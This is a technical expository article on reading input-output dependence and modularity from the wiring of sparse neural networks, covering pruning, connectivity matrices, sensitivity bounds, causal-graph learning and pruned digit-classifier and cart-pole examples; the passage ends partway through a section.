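# Reading dependence and modularity from the structure of sparse neural networks

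## Sparse networks and what their connections might show

A sparse neural network is one in which most of the possible connections between units are absent. Engineers build such networks chiefly to save memory, time and energy, since a missing connection needs no storage or arithmetic. A smaller group of researchers studies them to learn something about how a network produces its outputs. Ordinary networks have thousands to billions of connections, too many for a person to trace, but it may be possible when only a few are left. These researchers often ask which outputs can depend on which inputs, and whether the network divides into parts that can be understood separately.

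### A network as a graph

The simplest networks are feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction only. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the outputs a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Each layer contains units, also known as neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 0.5 when both its inputs are 1. If the first input falls to 0, the sum is −1.5 and the unit outputs 0.

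Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, write a whole network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) as

f(x) = ReLU(W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃),

where each W is a matrix holding one layer's weights and each b is a list of biases. Training adjusts these numbers, over many examples, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers.

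The same network can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each unit and an arrow from one unit to another wherever the weight between them is not zero. A path is then a chain of arrows from an input to an output. The graph leaves out the biases and the ReLU. Many researchers also drop the direction of the arrows to make the analysis tractable, as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes. This is harmless for sorting units into groups, but it would be a mistake for finding out which units affect which, because two inputs that feed the same hidden unit are connected by a path in the undirected graph even though neither influences the other.

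The wiring diagram of a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, doesn't show what the network has learned. LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier that researchers often use as a test case, has 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and ten outputs, with about 266,000 weights in total. Each pixel reaches each output through 300 × 100 = 30,000 paths. This was true before training, and would be equally true if the network had been trained to recognise letters or shoes. These networks differ only in the sizes and signs of their weights, which the diagram doesn't show.

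### Two routes to sparsity

One way to get an informative diagram is to train a network as usual and then prune it by removing the weights that seem to matter least. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) set out the loop that became standard: train the network, delete every weight whose size falls below a threshold (a multiple of the standard deviation of the weights in that layer), retrain the remaining weights to make up for the loss, and repeat. This reduced LeNet-300-100 from 267,000 parameters to 22,000, while its error rate went from 1.64% to 1.59%. Retraining matters a good deal. Without it, accuracy on AlexNet, a larger image classifier, began to fall when about a third of the connections were left, but with repeated pruning and retraining it began to fall only when about a tenth were left.

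A network with only 8% of its weights left may still be hard to read, because paths multiply across layers and can connect nearly every input to every output. In the LeNet-300-100 network that Han and colleagues report, the first layer kept 8% of its weights, the second 9% and the third 26%. If the remaining weights were spread evenly, each pixel would feed 24 units in the first hidden layer, each of those would feed 9 in the second, and each of those would feed an average of 2.6 outputs. That gives about 560 paths per pixel, or 56 from each pixel to each digit.

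The surviving connections clustered on pixels in the middle of the image, where people write the digits, and thinned out towards the top and bottom. Their pattern carries information that the dense network's wiring lacked, though this information is as much about the data as about the network.

What the pruning removes also matters. Deleting a whole unit takes out a row or column of a weight matrix and, as Hoefler and colleagues point out, leaves what is essentially a smaller dense network. This is convenient for hardware, but the wiring is no more informative than before, since every remaining unit still feeds every remaining unit in the next layer. Only removing individual weights creates gaps in the wiring that a reader can interpret.

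The other route is to impose sparsity while the network learns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, which they trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Training under this constraint has to produce a solution that works with few connections, whereas pruning starts from a solution found with all of them available. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability.

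In both cases the zeros are in the weights and stay there for every input. Much of the literature instead uses "sparse" to mean activation sparsity, where few units are active on any one input. A ReLU produces some activation sparsity by default because it turns negative sums into zeros, and researchers can increase it much further. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on the subject, says the motive is an expectation that such lists will be easier to interpret. A unit that is inactive on one input may still be active on the next, and all of its incoming connections remain.

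Mixture-of-experts models are also called sparse, which can cause confusion. They contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input through a few of them, so most of the model is idle at any moment. Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero. Readers can conclude less from an idle expert than from a zero weight, because the idle expert closes a route only for the inputs that the router sends elsewhere, while a zero weight closes it for every input.

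### Sparsity as a stand-in for transparency

Researchers have hoped since the earliest work on pruning that sparse networks would be easier to understand. Hoefler and colleagues trace this hope to 1988 work by Mozer and Smolensky on networks with tens to hundreds of parameters, and in 2021 they considered it an open question whether the benefit would carry over to networks with millions or billions. Newer work on language models pursues the same idea at a larger scale. In a dense model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to do many jobs at once. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a research bet that a model's computations may be less tangled if it has many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

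Sparsity is attractive partly because it can be measured by counting zero weights, which gives a training procedure something to aim at. Transparency has no such measure yet. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states the researcher's goal as minimising a model's error subject to the condition that the model be "interpretable" for some person h, but observes that nobody has settled what "interpretable" should formally mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same complaint about the field.

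There is reason to doubt that it aims at the right thing. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal definition in which a model is interpretable only relative to a user, and sparsity is one of several properties that may suit a given user. Its example is a model that computes a noisy version of "one or the other but not both" on two binary inputs. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot predict the model, but a researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a single ReLU unit, can. The whole model needs only a handful of weights, but that does not help the student.

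There is also some experimental evidence that a model can become more interpretable without becoming sparser. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small language models trained to keep only their most active units switched on. By several interpretability tests the models became easier to understand, with more specialised neurons, but their overall sparsity went down. Gao and colleagues, who score interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit (a subset of units and connections) that can do a task, acknowledge that this score misses part of what people mean by interpretability.

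### Dependence and modularity

Because transparency is hard to define, it helps to ask narrower questions about a sparse network. The first is about dependence, a word with at least three meanings.

An output depends structurally on an input if at least one path leads from the input to the output. A lamp depends structurally on a switch if a wire joins them, whether or not the bulb works. The output depends functionally on the input if changing that input alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs, as when flipping only the switch turns on the lamp. The output depends statistically on the input if, in the data, knowing the input improves a guess at the output. For example, a lit porch lamp makes it more likely that the television next door is on, even though no wire connects them.

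Statistical and functional dependence can each occur without the other. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top. Flipping either switch always changes the lamp, but if the other switch is up as often as down, the position of one gives no clue whether the lamp is lit. Conversely, neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar brightness, so a digit classifier's output can correlate with a pixel that has no path to the output.

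To find out what a unit does in a trained network, researchers often ablate it by replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many inputs. If part of the output changes, that part depended on the unit, at least for the inputs they tried.

Modularity, or whether a network comes in parts, also has a structural and a functional sense. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare it to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important and nobody can define. The structural sense is the easier one. A network is structurally modular to the degree that its connections fall into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure this with the normalized cut, a score for the division of a graph, which they compute from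 the learned weights without reference to the data or to what any unit does.

Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts do different jobs. In a restaurant kitchen, one cook may make the sauces and another the desserts, even though they talk all evening. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) borrow several criteria for modules from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, including that a module should respond only to certain kinds of input and that damage to one module should leave the others working. The first can be tested by measuring activity and the second by ablation. They repeat a warning from neuroscience that measuring activity can reveal little about how a system works, just as a picture of a car's speedometer shows how fast the car is going but very little about what makes it move.

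The two senses need separate measurements even in a single network. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies the same modularity formula to a recurrent network's weight matrix and to the matrix of correlations between its units' activities (a recurrent network is one whose units feed back into each other). *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the relationship between the two kinds of modularity unclear, though a good deal of work assumes that they always agree. According to *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), separate wiring yields separate functions only if the multi-step routes through the network also stay within modules.

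### Three strengths of claim

Someone who has looked at the connections of a sparse network may want to assert one of three things, each harder to support than the one before:

(a) this input cannot affect that output;

(b) this part can be understood apart from the rest;

(c) this is what the part computes.

Suppose a bank uses a sparse network to decide on loans from an applicant's income, debts, age and postcode. Claim (a) might be that the postcode cannot affect the decision. The evidence is that no path leads from the postcode to the output. This evidence covers every applicant, including those on whom nobody has tested the network, so it gives an assurance that no finite set of test cases can. But it rules out only functional dependence. If incomes differ between districts, approvals may still be statistically dependent on postcode, and may follow it closely.

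Claim (b) might be that the units that read income and debts form a part which an auditor can study without the rest. Filan and colleagues describe this as the practical promise of modularity, since analysts could inspect each module's function and then combine what they have learned. Weak connections between the part and the rest of the network are some evidence for the claim, but a small weight can still have a large effect if it multiplies a large number. The auditor therefore has to know the values passing through these connections as well as their weights.

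Claim (c) might be that this part computes the ratio of debts to income. For this claim, the wiring is only a starting point. The surviving weights in the pruned LeNet-300-100 show that the classifier relies mainly on the centre of the image, but not what it does with the pixels there. A claim of type (c) needs an account of the computation that correctly predicts how the part behaves on new inputs or under ablation.

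Some researchers seek such accounts one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, and so concludes that a large fraction of all parameters can be explained. The second fraction is less informative than the first, because in a model where one weight in a thousand is nonzero, it would be high even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. The zeros are evidence for claims of type (a), but only the fraction among the nonzero weights bears on (c).

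## What a missing path proves and what a present path does not

To claim that an input cannot affect an output, a reader has to check that no path joins them. A reader can do this by eye in a diagram with a dozen connections, but the pruned LeNet-300-100 still has hundreds of paths from each pixel. Matrix multiplication checks every input-output pair at once, and also gives an upper bound on how strongly each input can affect each output.

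### Multiplying the layers

Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues set out this calculation in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) as part of GraN-DAG, a method for learning which variables in a data set cause which others. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along a path to get its path product, which they loosely interpret as the path's strength. A path with weights 2, −3 and 0.5 has a path product of 3. If any weight is zero, the product is zero and the path is broken.

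A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices, from W(1) for the first layer to W(L+1) for the last. Taking the absolute value of every weight and multiplying the matrices gives the connectivity matrix:

C = |W(L+1)| · … · |W(2)| · |W(1)|

C has a row for each output and a column for each input. Its entry C(k,i) is the sum of the path products over all paths from input i to output k. This follows from the rule for multiplying matrices. With one hidden layer,

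C(k,i) = Σⱼ |W(2)(k,j)| · |W(1)(j,i)|,

where each hidden unit j contributes one term, the path product of the route through that unit. Each further matrix extends every route by one step.

Consider a network with three inputs, three hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases. The rows of W(1) are (2, −1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0), and the rows of W(2) are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0). Each row lists the weights coming into one unit, so the network computes

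y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 · ReLU(x₂)

y₂ = 2 · ReLU(3x₃).

The first row of C is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 3) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1.5, 0). The second row is 2 × (0, 0, 3) = (0, 0, 6). Together:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Output 1 cannot depend on input 3, and output 2 can depend only on input 3. The graph also has two disconnected parts. One contains inputs 1 and 2, the first and third hidden units, and output 1. The other contains input 3, the second hidden unit, and output 2. An engineer could run them as two separate networks without changing either output. A single extra weight of 0.01 from input 3 to the first hidden unit would join the parts and turn the zero in the top right corner into 0.01.

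### Why a zero entry is enough

Path products are never negative, so their sum is zero only if every one of them is zero. A zero entry therefore means that every path between the two is broken.

If no path of nonzero weights leads from input i to output k, no change to input i, however large, can change output k, whatever the other inputs are. In the first hidden layer, changing input i can affect only the units with a nonzero weight from it. In each later layer, the change can affect only units with a nonzero weight from a unit that it could already affect. All other units keep the same value, because they give zero weight to everything that might have changed. Output k is one of these units, since the change could reach it only along a path from input i.

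Allerbo and Jörnsten (2021), in *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders*, prove the same result with calculus. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs are a product of the weight matrices, with the slopes of the activation functions in between. A slope can scale a path's contribution, but if any weight on the path is zero, the contribution stays zero. The proof holds for any activation function that acts on each unit separately and has finite slopes, with or without biases. Allerbo and Jörnsten square the weights where Lachapelle and colleagues take absolute values, but the resulting matrices have zeros in the same places. They use their matrix during training to penalise all the paths between an input and an output as a group, which removes whole dependences and not just scattered weights.

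Some engineers rely on the argument when they design a network. In *MADE*, Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015) wanted a network whose d-th output gives the probability that the d-th input is 1, given only the inputs before it. If the output could also depend on the d-th input, the network could copy the answer, and its outputs would no longer combine into a valid probability for the whole input. They therefore gave each hidden unit a number m. The unit receives connections only from inputs numbered m or lower, and feeds only outputs numbered higher than m. A path from input d to output d′ requires d ≤ m < d′, so it can exist only if d comes before d′. They knew this before training and without looking at any data. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) extends the idea to other patterns of permitted dependence, and *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution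 with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) applies the original argument in particle physics.

C uses the absolute values of the weights because paths with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, can have weights of 1 and −1 into its two hidden units and a weight of 1 out of each. Multiplying the signed weight matrices gives 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output depends on x. With absolute values, the entry is 2.

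### How far an input can move an output

For ReLU networks, C also bounds sensitivity: if input i changes by an amount d while the other inputs stay fixed, output k changes by at most C(k,i) × d. The only property of ReLU the proof needs is that it never increases the distance between two numbers. ReLU leaves two positive numbers as they are and turns two negative numbers into zeros. If one number is positive and the other negative, it moves the negative one up to zero, which brings them closer together.

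If the inputs change by Δx₁, Δx₂ and so on, the sum inside hidden unit j changes by Σᵢ W(1)(j,i) · Δxᵢ, since the bias stays the same. The size of this change is at most Σᵢ |W(1)(j,i)| · |Δxᵢ|, and ReLU cannot make it larger. For the whole layer, the changes are at most |W(1)| · |Δx|, entry by entry. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses a sharper form of this inequality for a single layer. These changes are passed to the next layer, where the resulting changes are at most |W(2)| · |W(1)| · |Δx|. After the last layer, the outputs change by at most C · |Δx|. If only input i changes, by d, output k changes by at most C(k,i) × d.

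A zero entry is then a special case in which the output can change by at most 0 × d. When several inputs change at once, the output can change by at most the sum of their separate limits. *LipBaB* (2021) shows how limits on the individual derivatives bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the overall change in the outputs to the overall change in the inputs.

The true sensitivity may be smaller than the bound. In the worked example, C bounds the change in output 1 at 1.5 per unit change in input 2. But input 2 lowers the first hidden unit and raises the third, so its effects on output 1 partly cancel when both units are active. The slope is −1, −0.5, 0 or 0.5, depending on which units are active, so output 1 never changes by more than 1 per unit change in input 2.

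Path products have an advantage over individual weights because they stay the same when a ReLU network is rescaled without changing its function. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit, and its bias, by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, the weights 3 and 2 on the path from input 3 to output 2 could become 300 and 0.02. The path product would still be 6 and the network would compute the same function, but deleting every weight below 0.05 would now disconnect output 2.

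### Paths that carry nothing

A positive entry in C shows structural dependence, but the output may still ignore the input. Gonon and colleagues give a formula for the output of a ReLU network that makes the reasons visible. Each path contributes

(the product of its weights, with their signs) × (1 if every unit on the path is active, otherwise 0) × (the input where it starts),

and the output is the sum of these contributions, together with similar terms for the biases. C leaves out both the signs and the switches. It treats every path as active and all of them as pushing in the same direction.

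Contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output gives one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. The output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0 for every x, but C has an entry of 2. Software that traces which outputs of a program depend on which inputs has the same limitation. Hill and Dalle (2025) built such software to speed up the calculation of derivatives, and in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* they describe it as "blind to accidental cancellations". This is harmless for their purpose, since overestimating dependence slows the calculation without making it less accurate. But someone who used the same pattern to determine which inputs affect a network's output would wrongly include inputs whose contributions cancel.

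A path may also pass through a unit that never becomes active. For example, a hidden unit might compute ReLU(x − 5) and feed the output with a weight of 1. The entry in C is 1, but if x is a brightness between 0 and 1, the sum inside the unit is never above −4, and changing x never changes the output. Whether the output depends on x is therefore determined by the permitted inputs, since an x of 6 would activate the unit.

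Some units can be proved to stay inactive. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes Fast-Lip, a method that calculates a lower and an upper limit for the sum inside each unit over a chosen range of inputs. If the upper limit is below zero, the unit is inactive throughout that range and all paths through it can be ignored. This would settle the case of ReLU(x − 5), but not the cancelling pair, because both of those units are active whenever x is positive.

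A zero derivative at a single input is much weaker evidence of independence than a missing path. The derivative of ReLU(x − 5) is zero at x = 0.5 but 1 at x = 6. *NaN-Propagation* (2025) notes that engineers commonly evaluate a program's derivatives at one point and assume that any zeros hold everywhere, so the resulting pattern is only an estimate. Hill and Dalle distinguish a local pattern, valid at one input, from a global pattern, valid at all inputs. For ReLU, the local pattern is more precise because it reflects whether the unit is active at that input, but it may be wrong at another input.

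A local result can sometimes be extended to nearby inputs. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), a paper on planning software, calculates a radius within which a local pattern stays valid. The calculation uses how far each node is from its switching point and how fast its inputs can change. For example, at x = 0.5 the sum inside the unit ReLU(x − 5) is −4.5, so the unit stays inactive if x changes by less than 4.5.

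### From a fitted network to a causal graph

Lachapelle and colleagues needed C to learn a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and never form a loop. GraN-DAG trains a separate network for each variable. The network for variable j takes all the other variables as input and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for j, such as its mean. The strength of the arrow from i to j, A(i,j), is the sum of the entries in the column for variable i of this network's C. If A(i,j) is zero, the prediction for j does not depend on i.

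The matrix A also makes it possible to rule out loops during training. Multiplying A by itself r times over gives a matrix whose diagonal adds up the strengths of all routes that return to their starting variable in r steps. The graph has no loops if these diagonals are zero for every r. GraN-DAG combines them into one condition,

Tr(e^A) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables. The exponential e^A adds up all the powers of A with positive weights, Tr takes the sum of the diagonal, and subtracting d removes the contribution of the zeroth power, which is always d.

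The training procedure satisfies this condition only approximately. It stops once the left-hand side is at most 10⁻⁸, when many strengths may still be small but nonzero. GraN-DAG therefore permanently blocks a variable from entering a network whenever the corresponding strength falls below 0.0001. Because this changes the network itself, the strength becomes exactly zero and the proof applies to what remains.

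The sensitivity bound limits how much such a cut can change the outputs. Blocking a variable is equivalent to setting it to zero. In a ReLU network, this moves each output by at most 0.0001 times the variable's value, or 0.001 for a value of 10. If the variable is a sum of money in the millions, the bound is 100 or more, so a threshold for C is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs.

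If loops remain at the end, GraN-DAG removes the weakest arrows until no loops are left. Lachapelle and colleagues don't rank the arrows by A, because A can be well above zero for a variable that the network practically ignores. They attribute this to the two causes described above, paths that cancel and units stuck in a flat part of their activation function. They rank arrows by the average absolute derivative over the data instead, which gave better graphs in their experiments. This average reflects how the network behaves on that data, but unlike a zero in C, it doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs.

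Tests of GraN-DAG show how readily a flexible network keeps paths it does not need. One test used data generated from random graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows. Every missing, extra or reversed arrow counted as an error. GraN-DAG normally narrows down the candidate causes before training, then uses a significance test afterwards to discard causes that add little. Without these two steps, it made an average of 1,087 errors, close to the maximum of 1,225 arrows in an acyclic graph of this size. With both steps, it made about 6. The unrestricted networks fitted the training data better but new data worse, so most of the extra arrows came from overfitting. Removing all arrows with a strength below 0.3, without the other two steps, reduced the errors to about 29.

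Even a graph without superfluous arrows need not be causal. Suppose rain increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but a data set doesn't include rainfall. A network that predicts jams from umbrella sales will have a path between them, even though banning umbrellas would not reduce traffic. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that no such hidden variables exist. They also need the true graph to be identifiable, meaning that no other graph allowed by the assumptions could have produced the same data. This holds, for example, if each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the functions are linear, it may be impossible to tell cause from effect. Their proof also requires that the networks can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data.

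Nobody knows whether these conditions hold in a real application. On measurements of proteins in human cells, where the accepted graph has 17 arrows, GraN-DAG made 13 errors, compared with 21 for randomly drawn graphs and 17 for a graph with no arrows. All the methods in the comparison did worse here than on artificial data from graphs of similar size. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest this may be because the conditions are not guaranteed to hold.

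### A protected attribute with no path

A zero in C rules out functional dependence but not statistical dependence. For example, suppose a credit model receives an applicant's postcode and ethnic group, the law forbids lenders to use ethnic group, and its entry in C is zero. The model's output can still correlate with ethnic group if the model uses postcode and postcode correlates with ethnic group.

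Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city, and that the model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It then approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If the groups are equally large, someone who sees only the decisions can guess an applicant's group correctly four times out of five. This doesn't violate the sensitivity bound, which describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Among real applicants, group and postcode are correlated, and the path from postcode to decision is intact.

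A model can also use group membership and still approve both groups at the same rate, much like the staircase lamp. A model that approved only members of group A in the north and members of group B in the south would approve 80% of both groups, yet changing the group on any form would reverse the decision. An auditor can look at C to see whether a model uses an attribute, but has to look at the decisions to see whether they differ between groups.

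A missing path also does not show how the weights came about. If the bank trained its model on the decisions of loan officers who favoured group A, the model may have learned to favour the north for that reason.

### When a missing path is proof

The proof holds only if the missing weights are exactly zero in the network that runs. If an analyst leaves small weights out of the graph but keeps them in the network, the sensitivity bound can put an upper limit on their effect but cannot show that they have none. The weights also have to be the same for every input, and each activation function has to act on one unit at a time.

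Above all, the graph has to contain every route by which an input can influence an output. Germain and colleagues found it useful to add direct connections from the inputs to the outputs that bypass the hidden layer. These connections do not appear in the product of the two layers' matrices, so a zero in that product would no longer be enough to prove that an output does not depend on an input. The direct connections needed their own mask, and their absolute weights have to be added to C.

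An input can also affect an output through operations that don't look like connections. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so every probability depends on every score. Normalization, which rescales a group of values by their overall size, similarly makes each result depend on the whole group. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text using weights calculated from the text itself. Gonon and colleagues extend the path formula to networks with connections that skip layers and several other common components, but not to attention.

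A variable may also influence the decision through preprocessing, before the first layer. If the bank replaces each applicant's income with their income relative to the average in their postcode, the postcode affects the decision even if the network has no input for it. To prove that the postcode has no effect, the auditor has to start the graph at the application form.

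## A pruned digit classifier and a pruned cart-pole controller

The connectivity matrix shows which inputs can affect which outputs, but not how the outputs are calculated. In *Sparsity and interpretability?*, an online article with interactive diagrams, Böhm and colleagues (2020) tried to show this as well. They pruned several small networks and drew every remaining step of the calculation. They expected sparsity to help because zero weights can be left out of the drawing.

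### Drawing every operation

Their drawings are flow graphs. Each vertex is an input or a single operation, such as multiplying by a weight, adding, or applying a ReLU. Each edge carries a number from one vertex to the next. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has six vertices (two inputs, two multiplications, an addition that includes the bias, and the ReLU) and five edges.

A vertex can also show lower and upper bounds on the value passing through it, as in the Fast-Lip method. If both inputs to this unit lie between 0 and 1, the products lie between 0 and 2 and between −1 and 0, so the sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and the output between 0 and 1.5. Like the entries of the connectivity matrix, these bounds can be too wide when contributions cancel.

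The main experiment used a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and ten outputs, for a total of 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights. After three passes through the training data, it classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

Böhm and colleagues pruned it with a procedure from Frankle and Carbin's work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis". Unlike the loop that Han and colleagues used, this procedure resets the surviving weights to their initial values before the network trains again. Böhm and colleagues kept all 74 biases.

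With 539 weights left (about 2%), the network still classified 90.5% of the test images correctly, but made about twice as many errors as before. Its flow graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges. Most of the edges come from the weights, which account for 1,078 of them if each weight needs a multiplication with one edge in and one edge out. Böhm and colleagues found the graph too dense to give any insight into how the network behaves.

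The exact numbers of vertices and edges depend on what a vertex represents. *Growing sparse computational graphs with RNNs*, a similar project for small recurrent networks, uses one vertex for each neuron, and every neuron performs the same operation. Drawn this way, the digit classifier would have 539 edges and at most 858 vertices, which is not much easier to follow.

Two changes made the drawing easier to read. The first was to show the weights of each unit in the first hidden layer as a picture in the shape of the input image, which is possible because the unit has one weight for each pixel. Positive weights are green, negative weights are red and zeros are grey. This picture replaces all the multiplications for that unit. The second change was to draw a separate graph for each digit's score, though the drawing then no longer shows which parts several scores share.

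Some of the pictures showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like random collections of pixels. The calculation after the first layer was still dense, so Böhm and colleagues also drew the graphs for individual test images, with thicker lines for larger numbers. These drawings show how the network computes a particular score. For an image of a 1, a unit that detects pixels in the middle of the image lowers the score for 0. An image of a 6 activates some units that raise the score for 0, but it also has ink in the middle, so the same detector outweighs them.

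### Pruning only the later layers

A picture of 784 weights is no harder to look at than a picture of 20, so Böhm and colleagues stopped pruning the first layer and pruned the other two more heavily. The new network kept 95% of its original weights and classified 93.5% of the test images correctly. Its graphs were much simpler, and the graph for each score now fitted in one diagram.

The first layer contains 25,088 weights, or 94.9% of the total. If 95% of all weights remained, to the nearest percent, at most about 150 of the 1,344 weights in the later layers can have survived, and these are the ones a reader has to follow one by one. Between the two versions, the total number of weights grew more than 40-fold, but the number of separate steps in the drawing fell. Böhm and colleagues conclude that counting weights is probably not the best way to find the most interpretable network.

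A better count would include only what the reader has to track separately. This depends on the data as well as the network, because drawing the weights as pictures helps only when the inputs form an image. A loan model with 784 columns of financial data would have just as many weights in its first layer, but arranging them in a square would not help anyone read them.

Böhm and colleagues found it less clear what each picture detected in the second network, but much clearer what the network did with the result. Leaving the first layer unpruned also removed most of the evidence that particular pixels cannot affect particular scores. If every pixel feeds every unit in the first hidden layer, any score with a path from one pixel has a path from all 784. In the network with 539 weights, a pixel could be disconnected from some scores and not others.

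### A score that never changes

One exception in the second network is the score for digit 2, which is the same for every image. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the experiments in the Alignment Newsletter, gives its value as −2.39. Pruning apparently removed every path from the pixels to this score, leaving it to depend only on the biases. The row for digit 2 in the connectivity matrix would then be all zeros.

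The network can still recognise a 2, because it picks the digit with the highest score and so answers "2" whenever the other nine scores are all below −2.39. Any pixel that affects one of those scores can therefore affect whether the answer is "2". Böhm and colleagues describe the digit as a kind of reference point, chosen if the image sufficiently suppresses all the others.

The same happens if the network ends in a softmax. With scores s₀ to s₉, the probability of a 2 is

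p₂ = e^(s₂) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₉)).

Suppose s₂ is −2.39 and the other nine scores are all −5. The probability of a 2 is then about 60%. If a different image changes only the score for 7, raising it to 0, the probability of a 2 falls to about 8% even though s₂ is unchanged.

A network can have a constant score for one digit without any loss of accuracy. Subtracting s₂ from all ten scores of any classifier changes neither their order nor the probabilities, because the numerator and denominator of each probability are divided by the same number. The score for 2 is then always 0, and the classifier's decision depends only on the differences between the scores. Statisticians do something similar when they choose a reference category in a regression with several possible outcomes.

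An analyst making a claim about dependence therefore has to specify whether it concerns a score or the final answer. To include the answer in the graph, the analyst has to add edges from all ten scores to the softmax or to the step that takes the maximum. Every pixel with a path to any score then has a path to every probability.

Softmax preserves some of the separation in the wiring, because the ratio of two probabilities, such as p₇/p₉ = e^(s₇ − s₉), depends only on their two scores. If a pixel has no path to the scores for 7 and 9, it cannot change which of those two digits the network ranks higher, even if it can make a third digit score higher than both.

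### A controller without cart velocity

Böhm and colleagues also pruned a deep Q-network that plays CartPole-v0, a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each step it receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network estimates the future reward for each possible push, so the program can choose the push with the higher estimate.

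After pruning, the network earned the highest possible score without using the cart's velocity. Cart velocity has no path to either of the two estimates, so its whole column in the connectivity matrix is zero and no comparison between the estimates can depend on it. For digit 2, taking the maximum reintroduced the dependence because only a row was zero and the final answer also used the other rows.

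The missing column proves that changing only the velocity reading at a given moment cannot change the push. The cart's actual velocity can still affect what the controller does over time, because a faster cart is in a different place at the next step and the controller can respond to its position. The network's graph doesn't show this effect because it leaves out the physics of the simulation.

The result also provides little evidence about whether velocity is useful for the task. A controller can reach the maximal score without velocity, but another may use it and do equally well. CartPole-v0 stops after 200 steps, or four seconds of simulated time, so a controller that lets the cart drift slowly towards the edge can score as high as one that keeps it in the centre. The missing input might matter in longer runs, or if the cart started at high speed.

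The pruned network also doesn't show whether the original one used velocity. The original may have used it slightly, through weights that pruning removed because they made no difference to a score already at its maximum. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the velocity input in the original network and see whether its actions change.

### Testing what the pictures suggest

The flow graphs of the digit classifier show every number, but a reader still has to work out what the numbers are for. Shah looked at the graph for digit 7 and was surprised that the network seemed to require blank pixels in the top few rows. A person describing a 7 would probably mention the horizontal bar and the slanted stroke instead.

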